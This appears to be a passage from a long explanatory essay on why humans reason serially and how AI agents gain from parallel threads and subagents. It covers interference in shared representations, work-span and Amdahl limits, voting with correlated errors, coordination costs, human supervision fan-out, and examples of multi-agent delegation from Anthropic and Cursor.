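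Seriality may therefore be a worthwhile trade-off for fast learning. Ravi and colleagues built an agent that chose whether to practise tasks singly or together, and they divided its reward for doing tasks in turn by $1 + c$, where $c$ set the penalty for the extra time. The agent mostly practised one task at a time when $c$ was low, and did so less as $c$ rose. A brain that constantly meets new problems, and usually has time to deal with them in turn, might reasonably settle on heavy sharing between tasks.

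### Two inputs and two outputs

A smaller network shows how the interference arises. Suppose a network is shown words in coloured ink, and can speak and press buttons. It has learned only to read the words aloud and to press the button that matches the ink. The word drives its speech and the colour drives its button press. Nothing connects the word to the buttons or the colour to speech, so when the network is shown "green" in red ink, it can say "green" and press the red button at the same time.

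Suppose the network also learns to name the ink aloud and to press a button that matches the word. It can learn these tasks most efficiently by reusing its existing representations and connecting each of them to both outputs. To do the original two tasks together, the control system has to switch on the word, the colour, speech and the buttons. But this also activates the pathways for the two new tasks, so the colour pushes the network towards saying "red" and the word pushes it towards pressing the green button. Because both outputs now receive conflicting signals, the network can reliably do only one task at a time.

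Musslick and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict in this network. Reading the word and naming the ink are structurally dependent because both need the voice. Reading the word and pressing the button for the ink share no input or output, but they are functionally dependent because a third task, naming the ink, connects the input of one to the output of the other. Learning that third task is enough to prevent the network from reading the word and pressing the button for the ink at the same time, even if it never learns to press a button for the word.

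The network could avoid the functional conflict by keeping one representation of words for speech and another for the buttons, and doing the same for colours. It could then do the original pair of tasks at the same time, even after learning all four. With two words and two colours, this takes eight hidden units instead of four, and sixteen connections instead of eight. The difference grows with the number of outputs. A network with three kinds of input and three kinds of output needs three sets of representations if its tasks share them fully, and nine if each task has its own.

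### From four tasks to thousands

Researchers study larger networks by representing them as graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Each input is a point on the left, each output is a point on the right, and each task is a line between them. Several tasks can run at the same time if no two of their lines share a point and no other line joins one task's input to another's output.

The answer is easier to see in a second graph, the dependency graph, where each point is a task and a line joins any two tasks that conflict. The network's parallel capacity is the largest number of points with no lines between them. For the network that has learned two tasks, the graph is two unconnected points, so the capacity is two. With all four tasks and shared representations, every point is connected to every other, so the capacity is one.

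In *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021), Petri, Musslick and colleagues checked this measure on 400 small trained networks with 4 to 30 tasks. They forced the networks to share representations as much as possible. The best accuracy a network could reach dropped as soon as it attempted more tasks than the graph allowed.

One might expect a network the size of a brain to have room for many tasks that don't conflict. A simplified calculation shows why this need not be so. Suppose an agent attempts $k$ tasks, each with its own input and output. There are $k(k-1)$ possible connections from the input of one task to the output of another, and any of them could cause cross-talk. If each connection exists with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance that none of them exists is

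$$(1-p)^{k(k-1)}.$$

The table gives the results for $p = 0.1$. The last column shows how many tasks the agent completes on average if a single conflict ruins them all.

| Tasks attempted | Chance of no conflict | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 81% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 53% | 1.59 |
| 4 | 28% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.61 |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.001 |

The agent does best with two tasks, and the formula doesn't depend on the size of the network. Petri and colleagues derive a more general formula that behaves the same way. They also consider a more forgiving case, in which the agent gets credit for every task that doesn't conflict with the others. The average number of tasks completed then keeps rising as the agent attempts more, but more and more slowly.

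Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues (2014), in *Multitasking versus multiplexing*, had already found a similar limit in simulations. Their networks had between 10 and 1,000 pathways, each performing a simple two-choice task. In the main comparison, each input also fed 20% of the outputs, and this stray information pointed to the wrong answer 75% of the time. In their simpler model, overall performance was best with about 7 pathways active at once in a network of 10, and with fewer than 30 in a network of 1,000. In a model where each pathway gathered evidence until it reached a threshold, the best number was fewer than 14 even for the largest network.

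The claim that size hardly matters assumes that the percentage of overlap stays constant as the network grows. With 20% overlap, each input feeds 2 extra outputs in the network of 10 and 200 in the network of 1,000. If each input instead kept the same number of connections, $p$ would fall as the network grew. In the simplified calculation, the number of tasks that could safely run together would then rise roughly with the square root of the network's size, so a network a hundred times larger could safely run only about ten times as many tasks.

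A network can perform many more tasks at once than these averages if the tasks are well chosen. Petri and colleagues report that the largest possible set of compatible tasks grows in proportion to the size of the network, but an agent will seldom need to do exactly the tasks in that set. Musslick and colleagues also examined every possible network of a given small size and found that capacity was higher when the sharing was concentrated on a few outputs than when it was spread evenly.

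Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, proved that networks of any architecture trade off connections against parallel capacity. *Multitasking Capacity* (2018) gives a version of the result for networks in which every input and output has $d$ connections. Any such network has some set of tasks with separate inputs and outputs of which at most a fraction $9/\sqrt{d}$ can run without interference. With 900 connections each, that is 30%. The bound is informative only when $d$ exceeds 81, and the same paper describes networks that can run nearly half of any sufficiently small set of tasks without interference.

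### How well this explains human seriality

The simulated networks could do more tasks at once than people can. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that features of real tasks, such as more than two possible answers and several stages of processing, would lower the limit. Musslick and colleagues' results on randomly connected networks support the point about stages, because each extra layer adds another place where tasks can interfere with each other. So far, the models explain why the limit should be low, but not why it should be so close to one task.

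It is also hard to know how much overlap the brain has. Feng and colleagues defend their figure of 20% by citing maps of the macaque brain, in which about 15 to 23% of the possible connections between areas seem to converge. These connections link whole regions of cortex, so they are only a rough guide to how many tasks share a representation.

The bigger gap is between these tasks and reasoning. Musslick and colleagues note that they studied simple mappings from inputs to outputs, while realistic tasks often involve several internal steps or long sequences of actions. Still, the account probably applies even more strongly to reasoning. People use the same representations of numbers to do two sums in their heads, and the same words and working memory to work through almost any two arguments. If cross-talk is worst where representations are most general, reasoning should be among the hardest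 things to do in parallel. This is an inference, but it fits how much more easily people can walk and talk at once than plan two journeys at once.

### Why copies escape the limit

The case for thinking that a machine could escape this limit by copying itself has four steps:

1. Cross-talk arises when two tasks need the same units to hold different activity at the same time.
2. A network that learns many related tasks tends to share units among them.
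3. Two running copies of a network have the same learned connections, but each has its own activations.
4. Therefore, two tasks that would interfere within one network can run in separate copies without this kind of cross-talk.

The experiments above support the first two steps, though mostly in small networks. The third step is how computers run neural networks. Ravi and colleagues draw the conclusion in a footnote, where they say copies could bypass the limit but would need more memory and computation for each extra task. For a language model, the extra memory can be fairly modest because software can run many separate contexts through one stored set of connections.

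Subagents are copies in the sense that each has its own activations. A subagent working on a budget therefore can't confuse the price of a hall with a speaker's fee merely because another subagent is working on fees. Subagents can still interfere with each other in other ways, such as by editing the same file. People have no comparable option because they can't run a second copy of their brain.

All four explanations of human seriality suggest that an agent could reason in parallel by delegating to copies of itself, so this conclusion doesn't depend on shared representations being the cause. If the cause is a central processor or a global workspace, each copy would have its own. If it is a legacy of navigation, a machine without animal ancestors has no obvious reason to inherit it, and its copies could follow different paths anyway.

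### Whether threads inside one model escape it too

Threads that run inside a single forward pass are a harder case. In the networks that Feng, Musslick and their colleagues studied, simultaneous tasks had to share one set of activations. Most language models, however, are transformers, which keep a separate list of activations for each token position and apply the same learned connections to every position. Information passes between positions only through attention.

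In this respect, each position is rather like a copy of the network. Two threads that write at different positions would share what the model has learned but not its activations. This is inferred from the architecture; none of the studies above tested it. If it is right, isolated branches should be as safe from cross-talk as subagents until they join. Mutually visible streams would be more exposed, since one could pick up the wrong information from another, and only superposed threads would be fully exposed.

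Some evidence suggests that separate positions don't prevent all interference. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, studied models that process images as well as text. These models can describe complicated pictures but often fail at simple tasks with several objects, such as counting them. The researchers attribute many of the failures to the binding problem. A system that uses the same representations of colour for a red car and a grey house may lose track of which object is red. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the models' errors resemble the false combinations of features that people report, and that the potential for interference between features predicts how often the errors occur.

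Vision-language models make these mistakes even though they usually divide an image into patches, each with its own position. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traces the mistakes to interference in attention itself. It also finds that when a model points to objects through text, it carries out an internal search similar to human serial attention, and suggests that this may help the model bind features correctly. A machine may therefore benefit from working serially here for much the same reason as a person does. But several objects in one picture are not several lines of reasoning, and threads with clearly separate text might be much easier for attention to keep apart.

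The graph results may also be too pessimistic for large transformers. They treat two tasks as either sharing a representation or not, but tasks in a real network can overlap to varying degrees. A large model may also be able to hold several patterns at each position with little interference between them. Developers could train a model to run threads together, which should encourage it to separate them, as it did in the drone network. That network learned more slowly as a result, and a language model might too.

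## What limits the gain from parallel threads

On some tasks, an agent would gain little from parallel threads even if they never interfered with one another. In the conference example, nobody can finish the programme until the speakers have accepted, and a hundred threads would wait as long as one. This limit comes from the task, so it applies equally to subagents, branches, streams and superposed threads. Other limits come from combining the threads' results, and they affect every design, some more than others.

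### Work and span

Computer scientists use two numbers to describe how far a task can be split. The work, $T_1$, is the total number of steps, and the span, $T_\infty$, is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If every step takes one unit of time, the task takes $T_1$ with one thread and $T_\infty$ with unlimited threads. With $P$ threads, the time $T_P$ can't be less than $T_\infty$, and it can't be less than $T_1/P$ because $P$ threads do at most $P$ steps at once.

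In 1974 Richard Brent proved that a simple way of sharing out the steps comes close to these limits:

$$T_P \le \frac{T_1}{P} + T_\infty.$$

The bound requires only that no thread sits idle while a step is ready for it. Pollett (2015) proves it in *More Multithreaded algorithms* by dividing the time into moments when all the threads are busy and moments when some are idle. All $P$ threads can be busy for at most $T_1/P$ units of time before the work runs out. Whenever some are idle, the others must be doing every ready step, which shortens the longest remaining chain by one step, and this can happen at most $T_\infty$ times.

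Suppose a task has 100 steps of work and a span of 10. Ten threads will finish it in 10 to 20 units of time, and a thousand threads will finish it in 10 to 10.1. The extra 990 threads therefore save at most half the time, and no number of threads can make the task more than ten times faster.

Amdahl's law is a cruder version of the same idea. It assumes that a fraction $p$ of the task divides perfectly among $N$ threads and that the rest doesn't divide at all. The speedup is then

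$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

The table gives the results for a task that is 90% divisible.

| Threads | Speedup for p = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

Going from 10 threads to 1,000 doesn't quite double the speed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of up to five AI agents with this law. It found that teams gained more on tasks with more independent parts, though generally less than the law allows.

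Amdahl's law applies to a task of fixed size, but an agent with more threads may take on more work. John Gustafson made this point about computers in 1988. If an agent spends 10% of its time on serial steps and keeps ten threads busy for the rest, it does 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 times as much as one thread could do in that time. With a thousand threads, it does about 900 times as much. Extra threads can therefore help a superagent read more documents or try more designs, but they help much less with finishing a particular long argument sooner.

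### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Searching a large archive splits very well across threads because each document can be checked independently. If an agent has to look for a certain clause in 10,000 contracts, and each takes a minute to read, one thread needs about a week. A thousand threads need ten minutes, plus the time to collect the results.

A long simulation is hard to split among threads because each step depends on the one before. Consider a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. With 1,000 cells and 1,000 steps, the work is a million updates. A thousand threads could each update one cell, but none could start the next row until its neighbours had finished the current one, so the span is 1,000 updates. Parallel threads help a great deal here,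 but however many the agent has, it must still go through the 1,000 rows in order.

That is true of this method, but there may be a better one. Adding up 1,024 numbers with a running total takes 1,023 additions in a row, but threads that add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finish in ten rounds. You can also work out where a planet on a circular orbit will be in a thousand years without simulating each day. This raises the question of whether some tasks are serial whatever method is used.

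Complexity theory gives a partial answer. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Some of these problems are highly parallel, meaning that with enough processors (but not an exponential number), the solving time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Making the input a thousand times larger then adds rather little time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a highly parallel procedure. A highly parallel method for any one P-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in P.

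Most theorists think this very unlikely, partly because so many problems are P-complete and the known methods for all of them need long chains of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) assumes they are right and calls a problem inherently serial if no highly parallel method exists. The standard example of a P-complete problem is working out the output of a circuit of logic gates. Each gate is easy to evaluate, but only once you know the outputs of the gates that feed it. Many cellular automata are also P-complete to predict, including Rule 110, which is defined by just eight simple cases.

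Parallel threads can still speed up a P-complete problem. The thousand threads in the simulation could make it nearly a thousand times faster, but it seems impossible to get from 1,000 rounds down to something like ten. The classification also concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the cases people meet may be easy to split, and that a parallel method may give a good enough approximate answer.

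### Serial steps in a neural network

Liu and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with Sudoku. Solvers can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra solvers help much less. They argue that reasoning, planning and physical prediction are often like the hard puzzle, and that progress on them requires more serial computation, not just more total computation.

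This matters for language models because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so every forward pass goes through the same number of stages, however hard the question. Making the network wider adds work to each stage but doesn't add stages. If the assumption about P is right, a single pass can't solve inherently serial problems in general. Writing a chain of thought gets round this limit because each token feeds into the next forward pass. Ten threads that write 1,000 tokens each produce as much text as one thread that writes 10,000, but their longest chain of reasoning is a tenth as long.

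A written chain of thought can also be longer than the task requires. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats a reasoning problem as a graph of calculations, some of which depend on others. A chain of thought does one calculation at a time, so its length grows with the total number of calculations, called the work. In latent thought, a model passes its internal activations through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything down. Each pass can do all the calculations at one level of the graph, so the number of passes need only match the graph's depth, called the span. When a problem has much more work than span, an ordinary reasoning model is slower than it has to be, and parallel threads could recover some of the lost time.

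The gain from parallel threads depends on how the threads cooperate. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model gets a jumbled list of connections between points and has to identify which of two points is connected to a starting point. In one version, the points form two separate paths of equal length. The paper models a chain of thought as a series of look-ups, each of which reveals the neighbours of one point. If each path has 100 connections, 99 look-ups are always enough to find the answer. With 49 or fewer, the model is right exactly half the time, and a majority vote among a thousand such short attempts does no better.

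They also proved a more general result under a standard assumption from complexity theory. One long enough chain of thought can solve any problem of this kind, while a vote among a very large number of fixed-length chains stays close to chance as the graphs grow.

However, threads that shared their findings could do far better than threads that only voted. Each thread could take one point and list the points one step away, then use the lists from those points' threads to find the points two steps away, then four, and so on. Because the distance would double each round, paths of 100 connections would take about seven rounds. Finding connections is therefore a highly parallel problem, even though separate short attempts at it fail here. This is one reason it matters how soon threads can read one another's work.

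Liu and colleagues extend their argument to school mathematics, reasoning that evaluating arithmetic circuits is P-complete and a word problem resembles a small circuit. This inference is weak because an eight-step problem is short whatever complexity class it belongs to. Liu and colleagues also cite more direct evidence, an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck. On four mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning consistently did better than majority voting among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens.

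### Better answers instead of faster ones

An agent can also use parallel threads to make several attempts at the same question. This doesn't make any attempt faster, but it may give a better answer, especially if the agent can tell which attempts succeeded.

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 65% for ten attempts and 99.5% for fifty. If a program can check proofs, the agent keeps one that passes. In some of their experiments, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models to write out a path through the graph so that a program could check it against the list of connections.

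A checker that makes mistakes is much less useful, especially on hard problems. Suppose only 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of these and 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers are then wrong, and making more attempts won't change that proportion.

Without a checker, the agent can take a vote. If each copy of a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But copies of the same model, given the same question, are likely to make the same mistakes. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, represent this with a correlation $\rho$. With probability $\rho$, all the copies give the same answer, and otherwise they vote independently. If $q$ is the accuracy of one copy and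 $A_n$ is the accuracy of $n$ independent voters, the accuracy of the vote is

$$\rho q + (1-\rho)A_n.$$

| Copies voting | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

In the last column, going from 101 copies to a million would add only about one percentage point. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each copy is right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 independent copies is right 25% of the time.

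Averaging estimates has a similar limit. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten estimates reduces the expected squared error to 28% of what it would be for one. Averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 20%, and no number of copies will bring it below 20%. An agent in this position would gain more from threads that make different mistakes, perhaps because they use different models or sources, than from more threads of the same kind.

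### The cost of coordination

The discussion so far has assumed that cooperation between threads takes no extra work. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of extra work that several agents require and a single agent avoids. Re-exploration cost is the effort each subagent spends rediscovering what its parent already knows, such as that last year's hotel was unsuitable. Alignment cost is the effort of reconciling the results afterwards, for example when the hall is free on Thursday but the speaker is coming on Friday.

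Lin and colleagues turn this into a rule for deciding when to work in parallel. For a group of subtasks that don't have to wait for one another, let $\tau_i$ be the cost of subtask $i$, $C_{\text{exp}}$ the re-exploration cost and $C_{\text{align}}$ the alignment cost. The agent should run them in parallel only if

$$\sum_i \tau_i > \max_i \tau_i + C_{\text{exp}} + C_{\text{align}}.$$

The left side is the time one agent would need to do every subtask in turn. The right side is the time the longest subtask takes, plus the time spent on coordination. If four subtasks need 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 tokens, one agent has to write 10,000. With parallel agents, the wait is only for the 4,000-token subtask, so they would be faster as long as the two coordination terms added up to less than 6,000 tokens.

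SquidAgent makes these estimates in tokens because language models are bad at predicting how long a subtask will take. Over 59 subtasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.77 for tokens and 0.16 for time. Since even the token estimates are rough, the system runs subtasks in parallel only if the estimate for running them serially is at least about 1.9 times the estimate for running them in parallel. To meet that threshold in the example, coordination would have to use fewer than about 1,260 tokens.

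SquidAgent is also designed to reduce both kinds of overhead. Each subagent starts with a copy of the parent's session, so it has much less to rediscover, and the parent writes down shared conventions before the subagents begin. Removing either feature slowed the system down on the four tasks where the researchers tested this. But some work was still too closely connected to split. When SquidAgent wrote a mathematics reference book, it was faster to write the chapters in parallel and then write the four heavily cross-referenced appendices one after another.

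This rule is about time, but token use also matters. Running four subtasks in parallel doesn't reduce the tokens they need, and coordination adds more. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that on highly serial tasks, teams with fixed assignments used nearly six times as many tokens as one agent and were only 13% faster on average.

Communication overhead can grow faster than the number of threads if every thread exchanges messages with every other. Ten threads form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If each thread communicates only with a parent, a hundred threads need only a hundred channels, but the parent may have to wait for the slowest one. If each of twenty threads independently has a 5% chance of a long delay, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be delayed. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw less of this waiting when agents could choose their own tasks, because fast agents picked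 up work that slower ones hadn't reached. However, those agents also sent more messages and overwrote one another's files.

### Many weak agents or one strong one

A parallel agent may look better than a single thread simply because it spends more. In an equal-budget comparison, the money spent on extra agents could instead let one agent think for longer. Liu, Kong and Pei modeled this choice mathematically for yes-or-no questions.

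In this model, an agent's advantage is how far its accuracy exceeds 50%. Multiplying one agent's computation budget by $k$ multiplies its advantage by a smaller factor, $k^\beta$. The alternative is to arrange many agents in a tree. Each parent takes a majority vote of the agents that report to it and passes the result to its own parent, up to the top of the tree. Each message preserves only a fraction $\gamma$ of the sender's advantage, because short reports leave things out and readers misunderstand them.

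For groups of three, a majority vote among weak but independent agents multiplies their advantage by about 1.5. For example, three agents that are each right 55% of the time are right about 57.5% of the time together. Allowing for shared errors and lossy messages, each layer of the tree multiplies a small advantage by

$$\alpha = \gamma\,\big(\rho + 1.5(1-\rho)\big).$$

A slight advantage grows from layer to layer until it levels off if $\alpha$ is greater than 1, but shrinks if $\alpha$ is less than 1, so that a deep enough tree does no better than chance. With $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 1.125 when messages preserve 90% of the advantage but 0.875 when they preserve 70%, so a modest loss in communication can make a helpful hierarchy harmful.

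Even if a hierarchy helps, spending the same budget on one agent may help more. While the advantage is still small, multiplying the number of agents by $k$ multiplies the advantage by $k^s$, where $s = \log\alpha / \log 3$. The hierarchy is the better use of the budget only if $s$ is greater than $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, so that a budget ten times larger makes one agent's advantage 1.6 times larger. If messages preserve 90% of the advantage and the agents' errors are independent, $s$ is about 0.27, and ten times as many agents would make the advantage 1.9 times larger. If half of the errors are shared, $s$ falls to about 0.11 and the gain to 1.3 times, so it would be better to spend the budget on one agent.

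These numbers are only illustrative. Liu, Kong and Pei tested their predictions in simulations that shared the model's assumptions, and real parent agents can do more than count votes. The model also describes many agents judging the same question, rather than dividing up a task. But it explains why results for teams of agents might differ so much, since small changes in how well agents communicate or how similar their mistakes are could reverse the result.

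### One parent has to read the reports

When threads merge, some of the work becomes serial again. If each subagent's report is $m$ tokens long and the parent's context holds $W$ tokens, the parent can read at most $W/m$ reports at once. With a 200,000-token context and 2,000-token reports, that limit is 100 reports, however many subagents the parent runs.

The time the parent spends on reports also limits the gain. Suppose a task would take one agent 400 minutes, it divides perfectly, and the parent needs one minute to deal with each thread's report. With $N$ threads, the task takes $400/N + N$ minutes. The best choice is 20 threads, which finish in 40 minutes. A hundred threads would take 104 minutes, because the parent would spend 100 minutes on reports.

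A tree of parents reduces the delay. If 64 threads report in groups of four, and each parent also reports in a group of four, three rounds of merging take 12 minutes and the whole task takes about 18. But the top parent reads only summaries of summaries. If the venue thread and the speakers thread are in different parts of the tree, the summaries at every level have to include Thursday and Friday for the top parent to notice the clash. Liu, Kong and Pei prove that, in principle, a decision-maker with access to every original report can do at least as well as one that sees only summaries. In their model, hierarchies are useful because contexts are finite.

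Native multithreading may ease this bottleneck but doesn't remove it. A main thread that inherits its branches' full text doesn't have to rely on short reports, and a transformer can process a long passage in parallel much faster than it can write one. Working out what the combined results imply is the slow part, because the model has to write that reasoning one token at a time. Mutually visible streams could do some of this reasoning as they run, but they would still have to converge on one plan if the agent can carry out only one.

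### When the parent is a person

If a human directs the agents, as Mariven expected of the first superagents, merging is likely to be the slowest stage by far. Researchers who study robots have a simple way to estimate how many agents one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work before it needs attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the word "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. If interaction time is how long the person needs to direct a robot each time,

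$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1.$$

The reasoning is that a person can direct several other robots while one works alone. The "plus one" counts that first robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) developed the related concept of neglect tolerance to study how a robot's autonomy and interface affect the time a person has for other robots.

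The same formula works for software agents. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) describes planning a two-hour session so that each coding agent's output takes about 30 minutes to review. If an agent could work alone for the full two hours, the fan-out would be 120/30 + 1 = 5. If the review has to fit into the two hours, the agent works alone for 90 minutes and the fan-out is 90/30 + 1 = 4. Osmani's own limit is three or four agents, depending on how complex the work is.

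The formula overestimates the fan-out because it leaves out the delays when several agents need attention at once and the time it takes to switch between them. If the person in the example took ten minutes to remember what each agent was doing, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 4. Better tools can help people run more agents. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising coding agents, participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at once, about one more than with the comparison tool. Agents can also keep working while they wait. In the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent with a question for a busy human carries on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer itself.

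More autonomous agents raise the limit only if their work takes proportionally less time to review. An agent that worked alone for 20 hours and needed only 30 minutes of review would allow a fan-out of 41. But 20 hours of work usually produces more to review than two hours does. If review always takes a quarter as long as the work, the fan-out stays at 5 however long the agents can run.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) makes a similar argument using Amdahl's law. Some fraction of the decisions in a task are new enough that the agent can't guess what the person wants, and these are treated as the serial fraction $1-p$. Under Liang's assumptions, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from assuming that a constant share of decisions needs a human. The assumption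 could fail if agents learned a person's preferences during a task, and automatic tests or proofs could remove much of the reviewing. When only a person can judge the work, though, adding agents mostly lengthens the queue for review.

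## How an agent delegates to subagents

A language model starts a subagent the same way it runs a web search, by writing a request that the surrounding program carries out. In the research agent that *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes, the request is a function call containing a list of written briefs. The program starts a new instance of the model for each brief, runs the instances in parallel and adds their reports to the parent agent's context.

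The parent and subagent therefore exchange only text and any files that both can open. Much of the difficulty of delegation comes from what the text leaves out.

### One round of delegation

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a research feature that works this way. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of a request to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could otherwise be lost.

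The lead then decides how to split the task. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead's instructions. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents.

Next, the lead writes the briefs. Anthropic found that each one needs an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. At first the lead often wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In that case, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each had interpreted its brief reasonably, but the lead hadn't divided the subject among them.

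The subagents then search, judge what they find and choose what to search for next. The lead usually starts three to five of them at once, and each can use several tools at the same time. Anthropic says this parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with early agents that ran one search after another.

In the 2025 version, the lead waited for its subagents to finish, so it couldn't redirect one that was wasting time, and one slow search could hold up the whole system. A parent can also keep working while its subagents run. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the company's programming agent, Claude Code, runs subagents in the background and receives their results as they come in. This saves time, but a late result may contradict something the parent has already decided.

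Once the reports are in, the lead combines them and decides whether it needs another round. If two reports disagree, it has to choose between them or start another subagent to check, because it hasn't seen the pages either subagent read. When the lead has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the finished text to sources.

On an internal Anthropic test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, which would turn a score of 40 into 76. But the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent would, since in Anthropic's data single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information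 online. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens to solve the problem.

The 90.2% figure is therefore good evidence that delegation is a practical way to use a large budget on a question that splits well into parts. It is little evidence of what one agent could have done with the same budget.

### What a copy doesn't know

A person can leave a lot out when briefing an assistant who has been in the job for a year, because the assistant already knows which hotels the boss dislikes and which clients expect a phone call. A subagent usually has the same skills and general knowledge as its parent, but none of this history. Wilson Lin, who built a system of agents at the software company Cursor, advises in *Towards self-driving codebases* treating a model like a "brilliant new hire" who knows engineering but not the project. An ordinary subagent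 remains new to the project because it stops running once it has delivered its report.

The parent therefore has to write down whatever the subagent will need, before it is clear what problems will come up. A human assistant who gets stuck can ask questions, but the subagents in Anthropic's 2025 system worked from their briefs until they finished.

More information is lost on the way back, because only a subagent's final message returns to the parent, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the venue subagent in the conference example rejected a hall only because its website gave no price, the parent might never learn that a phone call could have supplied one.

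When one subagent discovers something that matters to another, the information has to go through the parent. In Anthropic's example, a subagent checking software for security problems finds a flaw in the login system that affects another subagent's review of the design. The parent has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has a 66% chance of surviving four.

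A short context has advantages, so giving every subagent everything isn't obviously the solution. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that context limits are generally no higher than around a million tokens, and that models often do better with fewer than 200,000. A subagent can read 100,000 tokens of web pages and return 1,000, leaving the parent room for its main task.

Software can give a subagent the parent's whole context, as SquidAgent does, whereas nobody can copy their memory into a human assistant. Brewpirate's *How Subagents Work*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, describes "fork" subagents that start with the parent's full conversation, including its reasoning and every earlier tool call. According to the personal notes at mythos.one, forks have been available by default in interactive sessions since August 2026.

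Forking makes the brief much less important, but the fork still returns only a summary. It also has no access to what the parent finds after the split. A fresh instance may well be a better critic of the parent's argument, because a fork starts with all the reasoning that led to that argument.

### Workers, peers and chains

Anthropic's research system has one parent and several workers. Developers also use groups of equal agents that share a file or database, and chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. Lin tried versions of all three while building a web browser with AI agents, so the project is unusually direct evidence of how each can fail.

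Lin began with equal agents and one shared file, where each agent could see what the others were doing and choose a task. An agent had to lock the file before writing in it, so that two agents couldn't write at once. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the speed of one to three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting but not the confusion. The agents also preferred small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts of the browser.

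Agents working as peers can coordinate with a simpler system. In Carlini's compiler project, several instances of Claude each claimed a task by creating a text file in a shared folder. If two claimed the same task, Git, a program that tracks and combines changes to files, forced one of them to choose another.

Sharing is most useful when findings affect one another. Anthropic describes a research team in which one agent reads academic papers and another studies companies. If the first identifies an important researcher, the second can see this in the shared store and look into the researcher's company without waiting for a parent to pass it on. But two agents may follow the same lead, or keep responding to each other's notes and use tokens without getting closer to an answer. Anthropic therefore recommends an explicit rule for stopping, such as a time limit.

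Lin's next design was a chain in which a planner wrote a plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to repeat the process. Each stage of a task in a chain waits for the one before, so agents work in parallel only if many tasks pass through at once, as on an assembly line, or if one stage has many workers, as in Lin's version. Chains are more useful for checking work, provided the checker has specific criteria. Anthropic warns that a checker whose only criterion is whether the work is "good" will simply approve it.

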